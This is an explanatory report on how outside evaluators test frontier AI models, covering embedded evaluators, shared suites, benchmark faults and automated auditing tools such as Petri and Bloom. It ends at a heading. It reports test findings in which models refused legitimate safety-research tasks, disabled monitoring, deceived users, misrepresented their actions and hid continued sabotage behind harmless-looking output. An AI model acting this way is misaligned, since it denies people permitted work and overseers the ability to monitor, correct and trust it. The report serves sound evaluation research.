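Adaptive testing helps less with long agent tasks, in which a model works through a job of many steps. A test suite may hold only a few dozen tasks to choose from, and running many models through each one to estimate its difficulty is expensive. Even ten perfectly matched tasks leave a standard error of about 0.63 units, or 16 percentage points. Adaptive testing also needs each result before it can choose the next task, while a harness could otherwise run them all at once. When the evaluator has four days,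 saving time matters more than saving computing. Someone still has to read the transcripts, because a pass or fail gives little information about how the model did the job.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to use evaluators in nearly the opposite way, by having small teams study one company in depth. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators work inside a company, where they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them, speak with employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

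In-depth testing takes a lot of labor. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI will use about 100 tester-weeks. The same labor would cover about 25 short tests if each took one person 20 business days and tested one model for one risk. But a short test of a finished model cannot show how a company trained it or what the company does with models it never releases. Findings about a company's methods may also remain useful for its next model. If Transluce finds OpenAI's own alignment tests reliable, for instance, other evaluators could reasonably spend less time repeating them.

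By December 2026, the two companies had announced seven arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people cover the whole company |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | The work is at an early stage, and Anthropic pays for it |
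| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Assessors can speak freely only with pre-approved employees |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

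METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on October 15. According to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

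Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which is for narrow investigations. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

OpenAI's program drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce describes its access as "not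 comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The scope of an assessment may matter more than access to Slack. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior and asked to analyze internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement thezvi quotes, that the agreed scope is "less expansive". He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

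Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC reported that OpenAI had earlier fired three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if employees think they could be fired for speaking openly.

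Even with better access, an evaluator still has to turn what it sees into a finding that others have grounds to believe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

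METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how hard the last step can be. Anthropic set up the study before the embedded program and treats the two as separate, but METR had deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent just over 11 weeks on the study, or about 28 tester-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

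METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the evaluators. METR also compared a private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one and found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have reached these findings by testing a released model from outside.

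However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment. A second team could check that judgment only with the same access and, most likely, a similar number of tester-weeks.

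## Shared test suites and shared results

When evaluators each write their own tests for the same risk, they duplicate much of the work. With a shared test suite, one team writes the tasks and scoring rules, and everyone else can run them. If evaluators also share results, some can skip a test altogether.

### Writing a test once

To repeat a test, a second evaluator needs the questions, the files and tools the model may use, the scoring rule, and software to run everything in the same way. Inspect, a free harness from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, gives these parts a standard form. The institute's *Inspect* guide describes a task as a dataset of prompts with correct answers, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer.

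One example in the guide is a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The harness starts a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run commands without affecting other computers. The model can use a Linux command line and Python, and gets at most three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text. To test a different model, an evaluator changes the model's name in one command.

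Each task in METR's HCAST suite has similar parts: a written instruction, a ready-made Linux environment and a scoring program that runs inside it. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, reuses some of these tasks. METR also publishes how long each task takes people, usually the geometric mean of their successful attempts. These times are expensive to collect because skilled people have to do the tasks, but other evaluators can reuse them for free.

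METR's *Specification* suggests that task writers set out how to score the task, how long manual scoring would take and which steps are hardest. METR's template for new tasks also has the writer arrange and document a trial run by someone else. METR's *How to create a new task* advises writers to make a new task rather than meaningfully change one that others already have, so that two evaluators who report a score on the same task have run the same version.

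A common format matters because converting tests is tedious. Apollo Research found moving its tests into its partners' software "quite painful", according to its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework, although it expected that converting existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. It also worried about losing control over design decisions. METR is making the same move, and its *Vivaria* page, which documents its older tool, recommends Inspect for new projects.

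Inspect also comes with a public collection of tests, Inspect Evals. It had more than 70 tests when Abbas, Waggoner and Olive described their first eight months of maintaining it in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute now lists over 200.

Government institutes were early users of shared tests. In 2024, the British and American institutes used two public benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the funder Coefficient Giving. LAB-Bench covers laboratory biology, including designing scientific protocols and reading figures. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks, the hardest of which take people days. Coefficient Giving had helped pay for such benchmarks, so its grants supported several tests by two governments. The institutes have since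 used public suites in their joint exercises as well.

Neither benchmark directly measures a catastrophic capability. Coefficient Giving points out that Cybench tests precursors to the most serious kind of hacking, but not whether a model can discover an important unknown flaw in real software. To test for that, an evaluator still has to write or buy a harder test.

### Work that comes back with every model

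Abbas and colleagues organize volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten, each under a project manager, to convert published tests for Inspect Evals over five weeks. The volunteers run frontier models on part of each test and compare the scores with the original ones. They investigate any difference above 5%. Such differences are fairly common because the original authors often leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. To save money, volunteers may run only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy, so they can miss rare but important faults.

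A converted test still needs people to read its transcripts. A model may fail because a tool in the sandbox is broken, or pass by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task. The maintainers check for both by hand and repeat manual tests when someone updates a test's code.

Elicitation is even harder to share, because prompts and tools that improve one model's performance the most may not suit another. Abbas and colleagues run every model without special elicitation for consistency, and acknowledge that this may favor some models. This is a reasonable choice for comparing models, but not for determining whether one has a dangerous capability.

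A made-up example shows how much sharing can save. Suppose a suite takes 20 tester-weeks to write and one to install, and each model then takes three tester-weeks of elicitation and reading. Five evaluators who each write their own suite and test four models need 160 tester-weeks. With one shared suite they need 85, or 47% less. If they each test 20 models, sharing still saves 75 tester-weeks, but that is only 19% of the 400 they would otherwise need. Sharing therefore saves the largest proportion of work when many evaluators each test a few models.

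### Sharing results

Sharing results could also save testing work that recurs with every model. Abbas and colleagues report that organizations waste computing power by independently repeating each other's tests, and they call for a trusted database of results. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built a public database with a standard record format. They estimate that rerunning everything in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding long agent tasks and repeated runs.

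Evaluators need to know how a shared score was produced before they can rely on it. Meta's LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 on the general knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different harnesses. Small choices within one harness also matter. In Inspect, for instance, when a task needs an AI model to grade answers, the model under test grades its own by default, but evaluators can choose another grader.

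Each record in the database therefore has fields for who ran the test, whether they built the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the score means. It may also include the model's answer to every question. But Batzner and colleagues could rarely fill in many of these fields. Their sources used 31 formats, and on average only 23% of the results in a format gave the temperature setting.

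In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 public results from 30 organizations. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature and maximum answer length. For agent tasks, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, which were always missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

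In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. If organizations often repeat each other's tests, as Abbas and colleagues say, they seldom publish the repeats, so readers can't check one result against another. Such checks are useful because scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for random variation, so some of these gaps may be noise. Their data also consist of public results, which may be better or worse documented than the confidential reports evaluators give to developers.

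Records of individual answers can explain why two runs of the same benchmark give different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the original one. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had altered their order. On another, one model's original answers were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. The average scores alone would not have revealed either cause.

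Individual answers also make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose a new model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an older one 60. From these totals alone, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the new model might be no better. Now suppose the records show that the new model got 14 questions right that the old one missed, and missed only four that the old one got right. The standard error of the difference is then the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions:

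**SE = 0.41 / √100 = 0.041**

The interval narrows to about 2 to 18 points, without another run of either model.

However, if evaluators publish every answer together with its question, developers may train on the test, deliberately or not. Evaluators could share full records only with each other, but they would have to agree on who may see them.

### How a suite wears out

A test suite loses value as more people use it and models improve. Its questions or answers can end up in a model's training data (contamination), which lets the model recall what it should have had to work out. Models can also score so high that the test no longer tells them apart (saturation). Many suites also contain faulty tasks from the start, and these matter more as models improve because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

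These problems distort safety tests in different directions. Contamination makes a model that has memorized the solutions to a hacking test look more dangerous than it is, but a model that has trained on the questions in a test of good behavior can look safer than it is. A faulty hacking task that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that was for a time one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, had both contamination and faulty tasks. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common fault the audit describes, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required particular implementation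 details and so rejected many working programs.

OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so 59.4% probably overstates the fault rate in the whole suite. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. A model that passes a test with unstated requirements may have seen the original solution, so its pass may reflect contamination rather than skill.

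OpenAI encouraged others to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so anyone who had followed OpenAI's advice had moved from one faulty suite to another. The company notes that flawed tests can distort its safety decisions as well as its measures of progress.

Faults may be more common still in safety tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent checked each task's instructions, environment and scoring rule for anything that would make the task unsolvable or its score wrong. It reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks overall, 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment. About half the faults in safety and alignment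 were in the scoring. Grading a safety test often takes an AI model or a long list of criteria, while a mathematics answer can usually be checked against a number.

When people checked 56 of the agent's major findings, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. The sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so the agent may be more or less accurate on safety tests. The agent also fully identified only 14 of the 21 faults that maintainers had independently fixed in Terminal-Bench 2, a suite of command-line tasks. The 42.2% is therefore a rough figure, but even if only half of those findings were correct, about a fifth of the safety tasks would be faulty. Removing tasks with reported faults raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%, which suggests that the original scores understated the models' skill.

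Models can saturate a benchmark quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories when the institutes tested it in 2024. Models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, at its first release, according to Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI later added a harder section, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

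Those two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the gain may therefore come from better questions, though the corrections could hardly account for most of it. FrontierMath does not test for dangerous skills, but a biology or hacking suite could saturate just as fast, and evaluators would then need a new one in little more than a year.

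### Private questions, rotation and expiry

Evaluators can make a suite last longer by hiding its questions, regularly replacing some of them, or setting a date after which nobody should rely on it, but each method makes the suite harder to share.

| Remedy | Effect on contamination | Effect on saturation | Effect on faulty tasks | Cost to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Slows it | None | Fewer people can find the faults | Other evaluators depend on the owner |
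| Rotating questions | Limits it to older questions | Helps if the new questions are harder | New questions bring new faults | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| Expiry date | Ends reliance on leaked questions | Ends reliance on easy ones | None before the date | Every user needs a replacement |

METR keeps most of HCAST private. Only 11 of its 78 task families are in the public set that *Think Fast* used. METR also asks task writers to keep their code in private repositories so that it does not end up in training data. For suites with both public and private questions, Coefficient Giving recommends that its grantees measure the difference between models' scores on the two. If the questions are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen some of them.

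Other evaluators have trouble using private questions, however. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to get results on private sets without risking a leak, and each owner has its own rules. The owner could run the test for everyone, but its staff would have to do all the work and would need access to every model. Privacy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers, where only a contract or technical protection keeps them out of later training. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but Coefficient Giving notes that OpenAI had access to the benchmark when it reported a score of 25% for o3. Keeping the problems private also did not prevent errors or saturation.

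LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, uses rotation. Its maintainers continuously add new problems, and a model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. Evaluators can keep some old questions in each edition to make scores comparable across editions, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked. Rotation also brings back the work of writing tests, which sharing was supposed to save. That work is manageable for short programming problems, but much less so for tasks that need unpublished software flaws or that take virologists weeks to design.

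Choosing a good expiry date for a suite is hard, though setting one takes little effort. A two-year limit, for example, would have been too late for Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4. The owner could instead retire a suite when the best model passes 90%, or when a gap opens between public and private scores. Evaluators could then no longer compare new models with earlier ones unless they ran the old and new suites side by side for a while, which would add work for every model tested during the overlap.

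For dangerous capabilities, the most practical arrangement is probably to screen models with a public test suite, then give a smaller private one to those that do well. The private test can correct false alarms caused by contaminated or easy public questions. It cannot help when a capable model scores poorly because its correct answers were marked wrong, since that model never reaches the private test. Evaluators should therefore check the public suite for such faults before writing more questions.

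### The same blind spots

Evaluators who run the same suite also miss the same things. If three evaluators each design a test with a 60% chance of finding a particular problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three run the same suite in the same way and the problem lies outside its questions, none will find it, and their agreement may look like strong evidence that the model is safe. In practice, separately written tests also share some weaknesses, because evaluators read the same research and have often worked at the same companies.

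Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own collection, warning that a central repository could lead evaluators to overlook whole kinds of capability and that an error in one test could spread to everyone who uses it. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by sharing the harness and sandboxes while writing some of their own tasks, or by using AI agents such as Petri and Bloom to create new test situations. This would save less labor, but they would learn more from a second evaluator's result.

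A shared harness carries some of the same risk. METR and Apollo Research are both moving to Inspect, so a fault in its scoring or sandbox code could affect their results and the AI Security Institute's at the same time. Running a few tasks in a second harness would catch some of these faults, if someone still maintains one.

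## AI agents that test other AI models

Shared test suites save evaluators from writing every task, but someone still has to set up new situations and read what the model did in them. Evaluators can hand much of this work to other AI models. An auditing agent improvises the situation while the test runs, and a judge model scores the tested model's behavior.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models. It runs on Inspect and tests more for bad behavior, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, than for dangerous skills.

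### How an automated audit runs

A researcher starts with a suspicion, for example that a model might switch off its monitoring software, and writes a "seed instruction" for the auditing agent in ordinary English. In one seed from *Petri* (2025), Anthropic's technical report on its auditing tool, the agent plays a hospital administrator who asks an AI system to review a difficult patient case. The patient files contain a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that favor expensive treatments, and the system has commands that can disable its monitoring. The researcher wants to know whether the system will disable its monitoring before recommending an expensive treatment that works.

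The auditing agent turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), defines the tools the model can use, and sends the administrator's messages. There is no real hospital computer, so when the target asks to open a file, the auditing agent makes up the contents. If the target refuses or says it is probably in a test, the agent can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. It can also write the opening words of the target's next answer, a technique called prefilling.

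A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as user deception or self-preservation. It has to pick out quotations before writing a summary, because Anthropic found that this order substantially reduced invented details. Researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the most worrying ones and revise the seed if the auditing agent misunderstood it.

Rolling back makes the results harder to count. A target model might disable the monitoring in one branch of the conversation and leave it alone in the next. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore report separately what happened in the last branch, whether it happened in any branch, and in what share of branches it happened. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

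### One scenario from seed to score

Anthropic used Petri to find out whether a model's written reasoning actually determines its answer. Each seed contained a logic puzzle, such as a list of statements about cats and carnivores followed by the claim that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The audit then ran as follows:

1. The auditing agent asks the target model whether the claim is true and notes its reasoning and answer. The correct answer is "true".
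2. The agent rewrites the reasoning in the target's style so that it leads to "false".
3. It rolls the conversation back, asks the same question, and prefills the altered reasoning. The target has only the final word left to write.
4. The agent records both answers in a fixed format and ends the conversation.
5. A short program compares the answers. If the target answers "true" again, it did not rely on its written reasoning.

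Researchers generated 8,000 such puzzles and found that models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easy ones. A simple program could score the results because there were only two possible answers. The hospital scenario needs a judge model to decide whether the target disabled the monitoring to escape oversight or for an innocent reason.

### The October 2025 test

For Petri's release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each ran every seed as the auditing agent, and the same five scored every transcript. Each target model therefore went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Averaging over several auditing agents and judges reduces the effect of any one model's bias.

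*Petri*, Anthropic's shorter announcement of the work in its technical report, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The technical report describes Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as roughly tied and the scores as having little meaning in absolute terms, because many seed instructions do not try to bring out the behavior being scored. A model's average deception score, for example, depends on how many of the 111 seeds give it a reason to deceive.

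The transcripts also showed that some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four possible causes and varied each one separately. Models were more likely to report when they had more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. A few reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story. Finding behavior to investigate was a better use of Petri than the ranking, since 111 seeds give weak evidence for comparing models but are enough to show what to examine next.

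### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Capable models can often detect that they are being tested, so the January 2026 update focused on making tests more realistic. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), another model checks each of the auditing agent's moves before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making chances to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%.

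Making the tests more realistic also led several target models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities for such actions. A model may therefore score lower because the opportunities were harder to notice, even if its behavior has not improved.

Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, including scenarios in which several AI models could collude. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best on the new set. Grok 4 stood out for acting without instructions and then misrepresenting what it had done.

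Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. It separates the auditing agent and the target model into components that users can change independently. It also adds Dish, which runs the target model inside real deployment software. Dish currently works with the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, which people use to write and run code with AI models.

With Dish, the coding agent supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditing agent no longer invents them. Much of the rest is still simulated. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that Dish normally intercepts the target model's commands and the auditing agent makes up the results. Coding agents also give the target details about the computer it is running on, such as the date and the current folder, and the auditing agent rewrites these when they contradict the scenario. According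 to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, test writers can also load a real code repository so that the target reads real files.

Evaluators give up some control in return. An auditing agent in Dish cannot prefill the target's answers, so it could not run the logic puzzle experiment. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends ordinary Petri for custom scenarios and broad comparisons, and Dish for judging the threat from coding agents that people already use.

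### Measuring one behavior with Bloom

Petri's auditing agent improvises, so two runs of the same seed can differ a lot. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* argues that this variation makes it hard to compare repeated runs or see the effect of changing one detail.

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, December 2025) is better suited to measurement. A researcher describes one behavior, and Bloom tests for it in four stages. First, a model studies the description and any example transcripts. A model then writes many different scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Next, an agent plays the user and tools in each scenario, without rewinding the conversation. Finally, a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

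Repetition matters because some behavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in 2% of suitable conversations, a tester who runs only one has a 98% chance of missing the behavior. Running 100 independent conversations gives the tester about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviors, or 19,200 conversations in all. Bloom's scenarios change from run to run, so researchers have to publish their settings with the result.

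| Tool | Question it suits | Where the target model runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | What might this model do that nobody has noticed? | In a setting the auditing agent invents | Transcripts to search and read |
| Dish | How does the model behave in software people use? | In a real coding agent, with mostly simulated results | Transcripts to search and read |
| Bloom | How often does the model show one chosen behavior? | In many invented scenarios | A rate for that behavior |

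Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to find out how common it is. Petri 3.0 integrates the two.

### Testing for sabotage of safety research

UK AISI has built on Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Souly and colleagues found that the basic version often produced unrealistic conversations, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built an imitation of Claude Code, in which the target model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditing agent throughout.

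They tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. The judge flagged a few conversations, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when the task was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

The institute later expanded this work to 297 scenarios and used them to test an unreleased version of Claude Mythos Preview and three other Claude models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, and almost no refusals from Mythos Preview.

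A new test gave less reassuring results. Another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, and the target model received it as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where it continued, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in its visible output, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

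This could happen when one model takes over work that another has begun, but UK AISI considers the results less direct evidence than those from the test for spontaneous sabotage. Finding no spontaneous sabotage is also weak evidence of safety, because all the models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked.

### The labor that agents save

Anthropic's clearest figure for time saved comes from the logic puzzle experiment, which took its researchers more than an afternoon to build from scratch. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They already knew what the experiment should look like by then, so the comparison somewhat overstates the time Petri saves. The few days that Gupta and colleagues spent devising, refining and generating their four sets of tests are probably a better guide to how long a new test takes.

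Judge models can save testers even more time. If a person needs 20 minutes to read a transcript, reading all 555 conversations for one model in the October test would take 185 hours, or more than four and a half weeks of work for one tester. If the judge flags 5% of them, reading those takes about nine hours. Any problem the judge misses in the other 527 will probably stay hidden.

Anthropic did not publish a cost per scenario with Petri's release, but a rough estimate for the judging is $3.75, excluding the cost of running the auditing agent and the target. Transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. If each were 30,000 tokens long, the five judges would read about 83 million tokens for every target model. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $416 per model.

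People still have to decide what to look for. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying ones written by people. When its researchers develop seeds, they spend most of their time listing behaviors a model might show. Making scenarios realistic can also take a lot of work, as it did when UK AISI imitated Claude Code.

Auditing agents do not replace specialists in biology or security. An agent that does not understand a laboratory method cannot make up believable results for it, and a judge that does not understand it cannot tell whether the target model's advice would work. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri's auditing agent may not be able to handle specialized subjects and complex software. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when a score depends on objective correctness, such as whether code runs.

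Evaluators still need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Even with released models, they learn less from the same tool when they have less access. Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. They found no mention of a possible test in the GPT-5 output they could read, but they could not check its hidden reasoning.

Automation can also create a security problem. If an evaluator uses Claude as the auditing agent to test an unreleased OpenAI model, the model's answers go to a competitor's computers unless the evaluator has a special arrangement. OpenAI may well forbid this, and the evaluator might then have to use OpenAI's own models as auditing agent and judge.

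### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic built Petri, chose its original scenarios and scoring rules, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An Anthropic model narrowly led the first published ranking. A developer that maintains a test can bias it in its own favor without meaning to, though the ranking does not prove this happened, especially as models from three companies did the scoring.

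In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that others would see its results as neutral. Outsiders could already inspect Petri's open code and change their own copies, but Meridian Labs now leads development of the official version.

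Anthropic's own use of Petri remains internal testing after the transfer, and Anthropic still decides which of its results to publish. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who will pay for Meridian Labs' work on the tool.

Petri also still depends on AI developers for the capable models that act as auditing agent and judge. Users can choose the models, but the sample commands for Dish use one Claude model as the auditing agent and another as both target and judge. In the October test, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better marks for alignment than the other judges did. The choice of auditing agent can also affect scores. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation and compared it with an ordinary version. The two versions' scores differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about six when other models did.

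Developers also decide what their models will refuse to do. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the UK AISI team format descriptions of the team's test scenarios. Its stated reason was that the research involved deception.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on any one company by combining several companies' models, as Anthropic did in October 2025, though this means paying for more runs. They could also run an open-weight judge on their own computers, which would keep transcripts private and prevent a developer from changing or withdrawing the judge. When Gupta and colleagues compared judge models with human scorers, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b appeared less suitable than most. Newer open-weight models may do better, but evaluators would need to check them against human scores before relying on them.

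## How often automated testers and graders are wrong

Researchers can count an auditing agent's mistakes only if they already know what it should have found. They therefore use auditing games, in which they train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether the agent discovers the behavior without being told what it is.

### The first auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with human testers. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the program that graded its answers during training. Four other teams received the model and some of its training data, and three of them found the goal, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026).

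People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic published the first success rates for AI agents, covering three kinds of work:

- An investigator agent looked for the same hidden goal and found it in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many copies worked in parallel and their findings were combined, the rate rose to 42%.
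- An evaluation agent wrote tests for a behavior that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behavior from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The three tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, though it makes sense that the agent with the highest rate already knew what to look for. The 42% may be inflated, because Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model while developing the investigator.

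### AuditBench

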